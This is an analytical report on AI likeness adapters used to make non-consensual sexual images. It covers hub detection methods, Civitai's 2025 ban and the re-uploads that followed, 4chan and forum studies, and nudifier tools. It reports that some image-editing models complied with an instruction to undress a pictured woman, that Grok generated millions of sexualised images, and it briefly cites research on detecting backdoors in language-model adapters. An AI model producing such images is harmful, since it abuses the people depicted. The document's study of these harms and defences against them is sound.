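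Journalists' findings don't show what share of such files Hugging Face catches, because outsiders can't see what it removes on its own initiative. But files with openly explicit names stayed up for long periods, and searching filenames is about the easiest check a hub can run. Leaving the uploaders' accounts open is also hard to defend, since a few uploaders supplied most of the likeness adapters on Civitai.

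### How a hub can find a likeness adapter

Names, tags and descriptions are the easiest evidence to search. Checking them catches the many uploaders who want strangers to find their files. While Civitai allowed likenesses of real people, its users labelled tens of thousands of them themselves. A ban removes the reason to label likenesses openly. 404 Media found that after Civitai's ban, people re-uploaded the site's likeness models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so a search for the celebrity's name would find nothing. No hub appears to have published the error rate of its text checks.

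According to Releasebot, Civitai stopped checking the captions that users write when they train an adapter on the site in October 2026. It now checks only the trigger word, the term used in a prompt to generate the subject.

Face matching uses face-recognition software to compare faces in uploaders' preview images with those of known people. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's account of its moderation, lists "Celebrity and POI detection" among the site's layers, where POI stands for person of interest. Civitai gives no figures for how often the detection works.

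Face matching is limited mainly by its reference set, because a matcher can only recognise people whose photographs it already has. Around 2024, a user called MajMorse complained in *Facial Recognition*, a request on Civitai's feedback board, that images of less famous people, such as those from outside the English-speaking world, could go undetected, and that moderators might dismiss a user's report if they didn't recognise the face either. Maiberg likewise doubted that automated systems could detect people who aren't celebrities. A total ban doesn't remove the difficulty, since the hub still has to tell an unknown real woman from an invented one.

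MajMorse proposed that makers of likeness models submit real photographs for matching, and that people be allowed to register a refusal. A refusal list would help people who know about the site and are willing to give it their picture. Covering everyone else would require a face database of the general public, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

A hub with a list of banned file hashes can recognise exact copies of those files, even renamed ones, without analysing faces. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, which is always the same for identical files and practically never the same for different ones. Civitai already identifies its models by hash, and Wagner and Cetinic's records of the deleted models included the hashes. 404 Media used those records to locate more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have checked its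 uploads against the same hashes with very little effort.

Hash matching misses every new adapter, including a second one of the same woman, though false alarms are not a concern. Nobody has published the share of re-uploads that are exact copies. According to Releasebot, Civitai began in October 2026 to refuse any file already live on another creator's page and to unpublish copies that its scans find. The rule seems meant to protect creators from copying. As Civitai describes it, the rule would not stop someone from re-uploading a deleted likeness, because the deleted file is no longer live.

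A hub can also load the adapter into its base model and inspect the images it generates. This can reveal that a file with a bland name and no previews reproduces a real person. The amount of computing looks manageable. At four seconds an image, roughly the speed that Black Forest Labs reports for FLUX.1 Kontext, generating ten images from each of 34,000 adapters would take one processor about 16 days. But the hub would be making new images of people without their consent, and it would still need reference photographs to identify them. An adapter may also show its subject only when the prompt includes the right trigger word. No hub seems to have published results for this method.

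*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) applies a related approach to a different problem, detecting whether an online image service is secretly running an adapted version of a standard model. The test needs only a batch of the service's pictures. It estimates the batch's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary, and uses this to distinguish the base model, a LoRA adaptation of it and an unrelated model. This could help an outside investigator who has no access to the service's files, but it does not identify whom the adaptation depicts.

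Reading the weights would avoid generating anything. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) develops a way to screen for adapters that produce child sexual abuse material. It begins with the correction *BA* that a LoRA adds to a matrix. Standard algebra splits any such correction into simple terms:

$$BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each term, *v_i* is the input pattern that activates the term, *u_i* is the change it makes to the layer's output, and *σ_i* is its strength, with the strongest term first. The detector uses *u_1* because it has to stay much the same for the adapter to keep drawing its subject. Changing the trigger word should mostly affect the input patterns, and rescaling the file changes only the strengths. The method might therefore resist disguise better than a hash, though this argument relies on a simplified model of how adapters work.

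The researchers trained their detector only on harmless adapters so that they would not have to handle illegal ones. The detector can learn to recognise age, for instance, from adapters of children and adults. They measured how many child-subject adapters it found and how often it wrongly flagged adult-subject ones.

Those error rates concern age, and a hub looking for likenesses of adults has a harder task. It could perhaps train a similar detector to separate adapters that reproduce a particular face from those that reproduce a style, which would give human reviewers a shorter list. The detector still couldn't establish whether the face belonged to a real person or whether that person had agreed.

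Reported accuracy is much higher for detecting backdoors in language model adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports no errors on unseen adapters for three families of language models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, so the software can detect something that harmless adapters lack, whereas no such difference separates abusive likeness adapters from consensual ones.

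### Complaints, screening and proof of consent

Removing a file after a complaint takes a hub little work and respects the wishes of the person depicted, who knows best whether she consented. But she has to find the file first. If an ex-boyfriend uploads an adapter under a meaningless name, she will probably never learn that it exists, and if she does, others may already have saved it.

Reporting a model can also harm the person it depicts. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, so a woman who reported a sexual model of herself this way would draw attention to the file. The company also accepts reports by email, which avoids the problem for anyone who knows to use it.

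Screening before publication makes the hub responsible for finding violations and can stop a file before anyone downloads it. Its value depends on error rates that no hub has published. Wagner and Cetinic's data cover roughly 231,000 Civitai models, about 34,000 of which carried the real-person flag. A detector that missed 10% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have let through about 3,400 likenesses and held up nearly 2,000 legitimate files. A hub could tolerate those errors if people reviewed the flagged files and uploaders could appeal. Civitai has an appeals form, but its stated philosophy is that "speed of iteration matters more than initial accuracy." Quick correction is a reasonable aim for pictures on a website, but it does less for adapters because it doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

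A proof-of-consent rule requires the uploader to show that the person agreed. 3DExport, a marketplace for 3D models, already has such a rule. Its *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy* prohibits any real person's likeness without "prior explicit written consent", and if the person has died, it requires the estate's permission where the law does. With this kind of rule, the hub doesn't have to guess whether someone consented, and a performer would be able to publish an adapter of her own face.

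However, a written consent form is easy to forge. The Civitai user who claimed to be requesting an adapter of their wife could also have written her permission themselves. For a serious check, the website would have to contact the person depicted, confirm their identity, and compare their face with the images the adapter produces. A website with a large pornography section would then hold identity documents.

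Even perfect paperwork wouldn't stop an uploader from avoiding the consent check by passing off a real woman as an invented character, so the hub would still need a way to detect undeclared likenesses. Consent also usually has limits, which the hub can't enforce once people can download the adapter. For example, someone may agree to an adapter for fashion pictures but not for pornography. Verified consent would work better for hosted generation, where the adapter stays on the server and the operator can check each prompt and image.

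### The case against a total ban

Civitai's ban removed lawful work along with the abuse. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media noted that people might want to use them to mock or criticise him. Fan artists lost models of film characters, and people who had made adapters of themselves could no longer share them on Civitai. Nobody has counted these uses, but they were a minority, since the great majority of the deleted models depicted female celebrities.

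How much a hub's ban matters depends partly on how easily people can do without the hub. A satirist with a good gaming computer can still train an adapter of Putin and publish the pictures elsewhere, and an abuser can train and publish in the same way. A ban may therefore do little to hinder skilled users, whether lawful or abusive. It has more effect on people who relied on ready-made files, whatever they wanted them for.

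A more serious objection is that payment companies brought about the ban. They are not accountable to voters, and neither Civitai nor its users had an obvious way to appeal their decision. Civitai's announcements never named the processor that left. The same pressure led Civitai to ban fictional material that harms no identifiable person, such as hypnosis scenes, so the rules reflected card companies' objections, which only partly overlapped with protecting victims.

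Reporters had documented the abuse on Civitai since 2023, and the site had responded with prompt filters and other partial measures. It agreed to a total ban about a month after tightening its rules for its payment processors. The institute whose researchers had counted the files welcomed the ban and said that it matched their study's recommendations, in a note added to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

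Pressure from payment companies lasts only as long as a site depends on card payments. When its payment processor left, Civitai planned to accept cryptocurrency within the week. In September 2026, according to Releasebot, it dropped civitai.red's rule against sexual content involving mind-altered states, partly reversing a restriction it had adopted under pressure in April 2025. The ban on real people has lasted longer, perhaps because new laws now support it.

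## Did the 2025 bans shrink the supply or move it?

The 2025 bans probably both shrank the supply and moved it, though the evidence that it moved is much better. Within two months of Civitai's ban on models of real people, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted adapters to Hugging Face. Tens of thousands of others may have dropped out of public view.

A ban that only moves files to other sites can also reduce abuse if some users don't bother to follow them. The most important measure is therefore how many people still download and use likeness adapters. Since the bans, researchers have counted surviving files and forum posts, but not these users.

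### What reappeared on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models of real people, but its users were already saving files. According to 404 Media, they had begun to organise on the chat service Discord earlier in May 2025, when Civitai first signalled that its rules would change. In July their channel still had hundreds of members, who were finding deleted models and re-uploading them. Some shared a program that copied files to Hugging Face in batches. The copies had uninformative titles, so the group also built a look-up site that matched each deleted model to its new location.

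404 Media used that site to check a list of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted, and found copies of over 5,000 on Hugging Face. That is about 10%, but the true survival rate must be higher because the count covers one hosting site, relies on the archivists' own index and was made while they were still adding files. Wagner and Cetinic also give a figure of about 5,000 in a later version of their paper, but they took it from press reports rather than making their own count.

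The 50,000 figure is much higher than the roughly 34,000 likeness models on Civitai at the end of 2024, but growth could explain most of the difference. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploaders were adding almost 2,400 models a month by December, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

The files were still on Hugging Face more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to Transformer, which found that just a few accounts had uploaded much of the material. Hugging Face then removed some of the files Transformer had reported, but a quick check of the same accounts turned up many more. The following summer, Transformer still found many similar adapters on the site.

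The total number of files Hugging Face has removed is unclear. In a July 2026 letter released by the United States Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how many tools capable of producing NCII it had identified, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. She asked for answers by 20 August, but Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published the numbers.

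### Copies across eight hubs

*Monet*, the broadest survey of where harmful models end up, covers eight hubs, including Civitai and Hugging Face. Its researchers used 99 search terms, such as "NSFW" and "nudify", to look for text-to-image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict. The language model GPT-5 then sorted the results using titles, tags, descriptions and sample images. By the end of May 2026, they had found 23,947 harmful models. Most were for sexual content in general or for copyrighted characters. Only 935, about 4%, were in the category for real people's likenesses.

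Comparing those 935 with the 34,000 on Civitai in 2024 does not show that the ban removed nearly all of the supply. The search terms describe kinds of content, so they would miss an adapter whose page gives only a woman's name. GPT-5 also had particular trouble recognising real people when uploaders used aliases or altered spellings, in one case missing a South Korean singer's name because the uploader had replaced some letters with digits. However, the researchers counted each version of a model and each copy on another hub separately, which raises the number.

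*Monet* also reports that 40.76% of the harmful models were mirrored across hubs. This is the share of records that a hub marks as coming from another hub, not the share of models that had a spare copy. Of the 9,760 records marked this way, 8,318 were on a single archive site that indexes models hosted elsewhere, so everything on it is a mirror by definition. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 records were mirrors, or about 9%.

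A record on the archive site doesn't guarantee that a second copy of the model exists. About 31% of the site's records linked only to a page on another hub, not directly to a model file. Many of the direct links led back to Civitai, so they would stop working if Civitai deleted the file.

The number of new records jumped in April 2025 to its highest monthly total. Nearly 62% of that month's records were on the archive site, and 79% of those were dated 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The researchers call this a mass migration and suggest that the new policy may have influenced where developers put their models. But because so many of the records share one date, it seems more likely that someone, perhaps the people who run the archive, copied Civitai's catalogue in bulk than that thousands of uploaders made the same decision overnight.

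Of the archive's records, 5,728 listed Civitai as a source, but only 997 of those models had gone from Civitai, so most were copies of models that were still there. Harmful uploads to Civitai also hardly changed, with 451 new models in April and 446 in May. But these totals cover every category of harm, and the ban on real people came only in late May, so they don't measure the ban's effect on likeness models.

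*Monet* gives no separate mirroring or survival rate for likeness models. Sixteen of these models depict particular online content creators and are described as trained on pictures from those creators' social-media accounts. Nineteen likeness models appear in software projects on GitHub. Hosted access may matter more for control, since 151 of the 935 models (16%) were available through two companies that run models on their own servers for paying developers. Customers of these companies can use an adapter without downloading it, but the companies can block it at any time.

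The survey also found copies of 2,099 of the harmful models listed in the archive on Hugging Face, stored as 3,820 files in 942 repositories (project folders). Only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Four-fifths of the repositories had a blank description or none, which makes them hard for other users to notice and report. The researchers found only 621 harmful models when they searched Hugging Face directly with their 99 terms. A moderator who followed the archive's links would therefore find more than three times as many, and would have only a few hundred accounts to review.

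### What an archive can't reveal about lost files

The last headline figure from *Monet* is that 11.99% of harmful models remained accessible after a ban. This is the 997 models missing from Civitai divided by all 8,318 on the archive site, most of which nobody had banned, so it is not the share of banned models that remained accessible.

The problem is known as survivorship bias. An archive contains only files that someone saved, so a study of the archive never encounters the ones that vanished. Suppose that a hub deleted *D* files, that *S* of those are still available in an archive, and that the archive also lists *L* files that the hub never deleted. Then

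$$\text{share of the archive that a hub deleted} = \frac{S}{S+L}, \qquad \text{survival rate} = \frac{S}{D}$$

*Monet* measures the fraction on the left, with *S* = 997 and *S* + *L* = 8,318. The fraction on the right would show how well deletion works, but *D* is missing. Nearly all such models survived if Civitai deleted 1,000 of them, and about 5% survived if it deleted 20,000.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, found that 63% of the models users shared through an archive had been deleted at source at least once. This doesn't show that most deleted models remain available. People go to an archive for things they can't get elsewhere, so we would expect a high percentage even if most deleted files had disappeared for good.

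404 Media's count is better on this point because its reporter started from a list of deleted files and looked for surviving copies. It also shows how much the keyword search in *Monet* missed, since the reporter found five times as many surviving likenesses in July 2025 as *Monet* found surviving models of all kinds a year later.

Counting files still understates how many people remain exposed, because one working adapter is enough to make images of someone. If each file had a one-in-ten chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of a person's *k* adapters survived would be

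$$1 - 0.9^k$$

This is 19% for someone with two adapters and 65% for someone with ten. The chances are unlikely to be independent or equal. Archivists probably save popular files first, so a ban would protect the most frequently targeted women least.

Private copies survive too, so a ban on a hub can only cut off people who haven't downloaded the file yet.

### 4chan after the ban

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines demand through 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread devoted to fake sexual images. About 12% of the comments mentioned a tool or other resource, most often a LoRA. These mentions rose briefly in July and August 2025, and the study suggests that people may have shifted to sharing such resources on 4chan after Civitai removed its likeness models.

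The timing fits, but the data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so we can't tell whether July was high compared with April or June was unusually low. Because June is missing its first eight days, the raw monthly total would have risen in July even if the daily rate had stayed the same. 404 Media's report on the re-uploads also came out in July and may have prompted more discussion on the thread.

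The comments are better evidence of how hard files had become to find. In July one user complained that since Civitai's ban people had had to make new adapters privately, and that he couldn't find any for two of the celebrities he wanted. Medeiros and colleagues counted 156 celebrity adapters linked from guides that users posted in each new thread, far fewer than the 50,000 that Civitai deleted. Many of the guides had gone offline by the time the study was finished.

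Asking other people for help rarely worked. Of 26,523 requests for images or resources, 983 (3.7%) received a direct reply containing either. Of 17,702 requests to generate an image, only 62 (0.4%) did. These rates are probably too low. Software labelled the comments, and it scored only 0.68 out of 1 in a test of identifying their purpose, mostly because it missed cases it should have labelled. The rates also exclude pictures that users posted without replying directly to the request. Still, even if the true rate were ten times higher, most people who asked for an image would not have received one.

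Some of them learned to make their own. Of the 172 users who posted fakes under a username, 71 had first appeared in another role, and 40 of those 71 had previously interacted with someone who taught others. Medeiros and colleagues see these teachers as a promising target for intervention. They may be right, but they don't report how many users talked to a teacher and never made anything, so the study can't show that the teaching led users to make fakes. One commenter said he had trained adapters of every girl he knew. A ban on a hub would not have affected those adapters, because he had no need to download or upload them.

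### Three forums and an estimated alternative

The most ambitious attempt to measure displacement concerns a different pair of events. On 28 April 2025 the United States House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which the president had already said he would sign. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, closed after a service provider cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened next by tracking weekly activity on three other sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, and they call the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors to them.

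A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because a forum may already be growing or shrinking. What the researchers needed was an estimate of how many posts there would have been without the two events, known as the counterfactual. They used the synthetic control method, which builds this estimate from parts of the site that the events shouldn't affect, in this case sections for other kinds of pornography. A program looks for a weighted average of those sections that closely tracks the deepfake section before the events. It then keeps the weights fixed and continues the average afterwards:

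$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\, Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j = 1$$

Here *Y_jt* is the number of posts in comparison section *j* in week *t*, *w_j* is that section's weight, and *Ŷ_t* is the estimate for the deepfake section. Suppose two comparison sections have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a week when they had 1,000 and 500 posts, the estimate would be 850. If the deepfake section actually had 1,200 posts, the gap would be 350.

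Gaps also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the procedure on each comparison section as though the events had targeted it. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the events by the average squared gap before them. A high ratio means the section matched its estimate well before the events and poorly afterward. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of the 27 sections, the probability that it ranks first by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

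The results below are average weekly differences from the counterfactual over the 23 weeks after the House vote. The weekly averages are rough, and come from dividing each section's total posts by the length of the study.

| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Weekly average | Gap per week | Rank of ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | about 1,500 | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
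| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | – | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | about 900 | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | – | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | about 200 | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | about 500 | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | about 10,000 | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

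The increases on Website A and 4chan were large, at roughly half and a third of the sections' average weekly posts. On Website B, the increase in AI-generated posts was just over a tenth, and the other two categories showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mostly moved the activity to other platforms rather than suppressing it.

The evidence that supply did not shrink is fairly convincing, since no section fell by a statistically significant amount and the largest ones grew. The evidence that the two events caused this growth is much weaker.

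Posts on Website A began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The researchers reran the analysis with a starting date of 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio rose from 79 to 635. They treat this as a robustness check and suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. A simpler explanation is that something else was driving growth on Website A before the House voted or MrDeepfakes closed.

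All of 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote, so the requests board may simply have recovered faster than the others. With only ten boards to compare, the lowest possible *p* is 0.100, so even the strongest result would have been weak evidence.

For all three sites, the method also assumes that without the two events, deepfakes would have kept pace with the same mix of other pornography. But image generators kept getting better and easier to use throughout 2025, which would have increased AI-made material and done little for, say, posts of vintage photographs. None of the comparison sections reflects that trend. Posts tagged "AI-generated" could easily have outgrown everything else on Website B even if Congress had done nothing.

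MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Its final months may have been busier than average, but the extra posts per week on Website A alone were more than five times that average. Displaced users could account for some of the increase, but these figures also suggest that most of it probably came from people who were new to this activity or were posting more than before.

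The study wasn't designed to measure the effect of Civitai's ban, and it counts posts regardless of the tool used to make the images. Even so, the ban took effect about four weeks after the House vote, so most of the 23 weeks came after it. If losing 50,000 adapters had sharply reduced the number of fakes people could make, one might expect a drop on at least one of these sites. The only hint of a drop is in Website B's "Celebrities" category, where a shortage of celebrity adapters should show up first. But seven of the other sections had higher ratios, the category may include genuine photographs, and users may just have stopped applying the tag.

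The 4chan board is poor evidence of the ban's effects. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for fake sexual images, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as classmates, co-workers and girlfriends, few of whom would ever have had an adapter on Civitai.

### Does extra effort put people off?

Before the ban, anyone could type an actress's name into Civitai's search box and have an adapter within a minute or so. Afterwards they had to learn that an archive existed, find it, and follow its links to a file with a meaningless name. These steps would hardly slow a determined user, but someone acting on a whim might well give up. If many of the site's 15 million downloads of likeness models came from such people, the ban could have prevented a great deal of abuse even though thousands of files survived.

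The evidence is thin and mixed. The user who couldn't find his two celebrities, the dead guides and the thousands of unanswered requests suggest that the bans shrank the supply. But Transformer reported that finding the re-uploaded files "was not difficult" with the public look-up tool, and the 4chan guides reappeared in every new thread, where a newcomer would see them.

Evidence from earlier bans is mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some studies in which banning a community reduced activity on the platform that imposed the ban, and others in which the community's members stayed active elsewhere. MrDeepfakes itself grew out of displacement. It opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

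Download figures would be the most direct test. Civitai's likeness models drew an average of roughly 600,000 downloads a month between the site's opening and the end of 2024. Each file has an identifying hash, so a researcher could match re-uploaded copies to the originals and compare their monthly downloads before and after the ban. A combined 50,000 downloads a month for the surviving copies would suggest that the ban had worked well, while 500,000 would suggest that it had little effect. Hugging Face publishes monthly download counts for each repository, but about a third of the repositories that *Monet* traced hold more than 100 model files each, so the company would probably have to release figures for individual files.

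A second test could count the fake images. Most discussion threads on Website A focus on a single person, so a researcher could count new fakes by person. Among people whose adapters Civitai deleted, the researcher could compare how the counts changed after May 2025 for those whose adapters survive as copies elsewhere and those whose adapters do not. If posts fell only for the second group, this would be good evidence that deletion protects them. Archivists favour popular subjects, so the groups would differ from the start and the researcher would have to compare trends rather than totals. The researcher would also need to keep the list of people confidential, because it would name abuse victims.

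Looking at images can reveal likenesses that download counts miss because they were made without an adapter. If downloads of likeness adapters fell after the ban, some users may have given up, but others may have switched to image-editing models, which don't need one.

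## How much of the abuse still needs a trained adapter?

Researchers traced sexual fakes on a 4chan board back to the models that produced them. Likeness adapters probably account for no more than about a third of the fakes there, and seem to be used mainly to abuse famous people. Someone who wants a sexual fake of a classmate can usually get one from a single photograph, using an image-editing model, a video model or a website that runs one of these.

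### Six weeks on 4chan

*From Celebrities to Anyone* covers 4chan's board for adult requests from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Users post a photograph of someone, usually clothed, and ask for a sexual version, which others with the software sometimes make. The researchers collected 3,661 threads with 49,874 images and videos, then used a series of automated classifiers to identify the synthetic sexual material. They counted 24,105 items: 13,539 wholly generated images, 2,363 real photographs in which software had changed only the clothed parts, and 8,203 videos, most of them five to eight seconds long.

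People who are not celebrities made up 55.8% of the subjects. The study defines celebrity broadly, so that anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform counts. The two groups differed in several ways:

| | Celebrities | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Share of videos | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Images made with SDXL | 36.4% | 18.2% |
| Videos made with Wan | 61.0% | 70.7% |
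| Requests | 4,261 | 12,615 |
| Requests with a matching fake in the thread | 25.2% | 21.7% |

SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and Wan is an open-weight video model. The SDXL row covers only wholly generated images.

All of these numbers depend on the classifiers, and the least reliable is the one that separates celebrities from other people. It uses Google's Gemini model twice, first to identify the face and then to check the answer against the whole picture. Its answers matched human labels on 88 of 100 test images. Gemini was instructed to name a celebrity only when it was very confident, and to treat a messy background or uneven lighting as a sign of an ordinary person, so most of the mistakes were probably minor celebrities labelled as private people. If all of them were, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 44%, so the finding that they are the majority of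 subjects is uncertain. The requests are better evidence, because three-quarters of them were for non-celebrities, which would still be a clear majority after subtracting 12 percentage points.

Other errors could affect the total. The researchers trained and tested their detector for altered clothing on only 206 pictures from the same board. It made no mistakes on the 42 pictures held back for testing, but a detector with a true error rate of 7% would also make none about one time in twenty. The researchers also counted every video as a synthetic sexual fake, because more than 98% of a sample of 200 were.

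### Which models made the fakes

The researchers used Hive, a commercial detector that ranks the likeliest sources, to identify which model produced each item. They took the top-ranked source for each image and a majority vote over five frames for each video. They report no error rate for this step. They left out the photographs with altered clothing because Hive often classifies those as real.

Stable Diffusion and SDXL together produced 42.4% of the wholly generated images, and Flux produced another 15.3%. SDXL was twice as common in images of celebrities as in images of other people. The researchers attribute this to the many ready-made SDXL adapters of celebrities available to download.

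Mislabelled subjects would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the real gap is probably wider. Suppose that 12% of each group in fact belongs to the other. If *c* is SDXL's true share for celebrities and *o* its true share for everyone else, then

$$0.88c + 0.12o = 36.4, \qquad 0.12c + 0.88o = 18.2$$

which gives about 39% for celebrities and 15% for everyone else.

However, the gap is only circumstantial evidence about adapters. Hive identifies the base model but can't detect whether the maker added a likeness adapter. SDXL can also reproduce a face from one photograph through a general component such as IP-Adapter.

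The files that users shared support the researchers' explanation. Threads and the guides they linked to contained 4,216 working links to models, and publishers described 1,451 of these models as sexually explicit. Of the explicit models, 864 were LoRAs that each depicted a specific person. Together they covered 492 celebrities, nearly all of them women. SDXL was the most common base model among the linked models, as it was among the celebrity images. Almost all the explicit models came through a single archive. Hubs had deleted most of the archive's files at least once, so hub bans had not cut these users off.

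The two groups differ much less in videos. Wan generated 66.5% of all videos, and its share was somewhat higher for private people than for celebrities. The researchers say this is because a video model can animate a single photograph of anyone, without an adapter trained on that person.

These figures suggest that roughly a third of the board's fakes, at most, needed a likeness adapter. Stable Diffusion, SDXL and Flux generated about 7,800 of the images, or 32% of all the fakes, and the estimate assumes that every one of those images used an adapter. It could be too low, because Wan and perhaps some of the other image models also accept adapters, and someone can make a still picture with an adapter and then animate it. But many of the 7,800 images probably involved no adapter, so a third seems more likely to be too high than too low.

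Adapters don't seem to account for all the celebrity fakes either. The researchers identified 2,700 celebrities in the material, more than five times as many as the shared adapters covered. Users will have found adapters for some of the others elsewhere. But the 50 most targeted celebrities accounted for 38% of the celebrity material, while the remaining 2,650 averaged two or three items each. Finding or training an adapter is worth the effort for hundreds of pictures of one actress, but much less so for two.

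### Could private adapters be hiding from view?

The shared files are poor evidence about adapters of private people, because someone who trains one has little reason to post a link to it. We would expect shared adapters to depict celebrities even if adapters of private people were common.

The board's requests have a similar gap, because people post them when they can't make the fake themselves. Someone who can train an adapter of his ex-girlfriend doesn't need to ask, so he won't appear in any study of the board unless he posts the results there.

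The images are more informative than the links because they include any that users made with unshared adapters and then posted. SDXL accounts for 18.2% of the wholly generated images of private people, so many unshared adapters could be in use. But that share is half the figure for celebrities, and private people are also over-represented in videos, which need only one photograph.

Other biases may inflate the apparent share of private people among victims. Celebrity fakes are available on other sites, so people come to a request board for subjects they can't find elsewhere. Some of the board's most active makers also accept only requests for people the requester knows. Six of the top ten had opened threads with rules about whom they would depict. A few makers' preferences can shift the totals, since 61 named accounts posted about a fifth of all the fakes.

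For the same reason, the study can't establish that abuse has moved from celebrities to private people over time. *From Celebrities to Anyone* contrasts its 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier work and calls the difference a shift, but the earlier research looked at places such as MrDeepfakes, whose rules allowed only celebrities. Private people were already the apparent targets of most requests on the same 4chan board in 2025. The researchers give good reasons why earlier studies would have missed private victims. They found fakes of one celebrity in 38 threads, whereas a fake of a private person rarely appeared outside its original thread.

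Hawkins and colleagues put the minimum for training an adapter at 20 or so photographs, which makes people who are photographed for a living easier to target. Tools that need only one photograph remove that difference, and the user doesn't have to train anything. We should therefore expect most people who target an acquaintance to use these tools, whether or not the number of such people has grown.

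### One photograph on someone else's server

Many of these tools run on a website, so the user doesn't need a powerful computer either. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users* reports that more and more commercial "nudifier" sites can turn a single photo of a real person into a short explicit video or a picture of her in a sexual pose. Some charge as little as six cents an image.

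General-purpose services, which need no likeness adapter, may produce far more abusive images than appear on the 4chan board. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to generate about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is roughly 270,000 a day, compared with about 590 a day on the board. The comparison is loose because "sexualised" covers more than the explicit material the board study counted. Even if only one in a hundred of the Grok images was an explicit fake of a real person, Grok would have produced over four times as many per day as appeared on the board.

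Hugging Face also hosts tools of this kind in Spaces, a part of the site that has little to do with adapter files. Spaces are small web applications that let visitors try a model in the browser, usually for free, and the site had 1.5 million of them in July 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an investigation for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined the safeguards on Spaces, what the models behind them would do, and what visitors asked for.

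To look for safeguards, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. According to Senator Hassan's letter, which the Joint Economic Committee released, the review covered nearly 500 Spaces, so about 15 showed such signs. This method could miss safeguards outside the code, such as a filter run by another company that the Space sends its requests to, and the language model could have misread some programs.

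The second test suggests that hidden filters were blocking little, at least for image editing. Bouchaud and Semenzin took the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces and gave each one a picture of a woman, AI-generated to avoid harming anyone, with one plain instruction to undress her. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. One picture and one instruction can't show how often a model would comply, but the result shows that an ordinary visitor would need no skill to get such an image.

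### What visitors asked for

For the third part, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people submitted. The Spaces never produced a picture and showed every visitor an error message. The researchers stored no account names or addresses. In a week they logged 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked part of the sorting by hand.

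About 73% of the submissions were sexual. Of these, 83% asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. That is around 650 requests, or 60% of all submissions, and women were the subject in 95% of them. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

The investigators treat 73% as a lower bound for what such Spaces handle, because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. That seems too confident, since a visitor who gets an error message may well reword the request and try again, and the logs don't identify users, so one person could account for dozens of entries. People who want to remove a background can also use many other services, while mainstream services turn away people who want a nude. The percentage describes the demand these Spaces met that week well, but it doesn't generalize well to image editing as a whole.

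Only 3.6% of the submissions, or about 39, involved a recognisable individual, while celebrities made up 44% of the subjects on 4chan. People on 4chan make fakes partly for an audience, which rewards famous subjects, whereas a visitor to a Space expects to be the only one who sees the result. The logs therefore support the idea that data from public sites overstate the share of victims who are famous.

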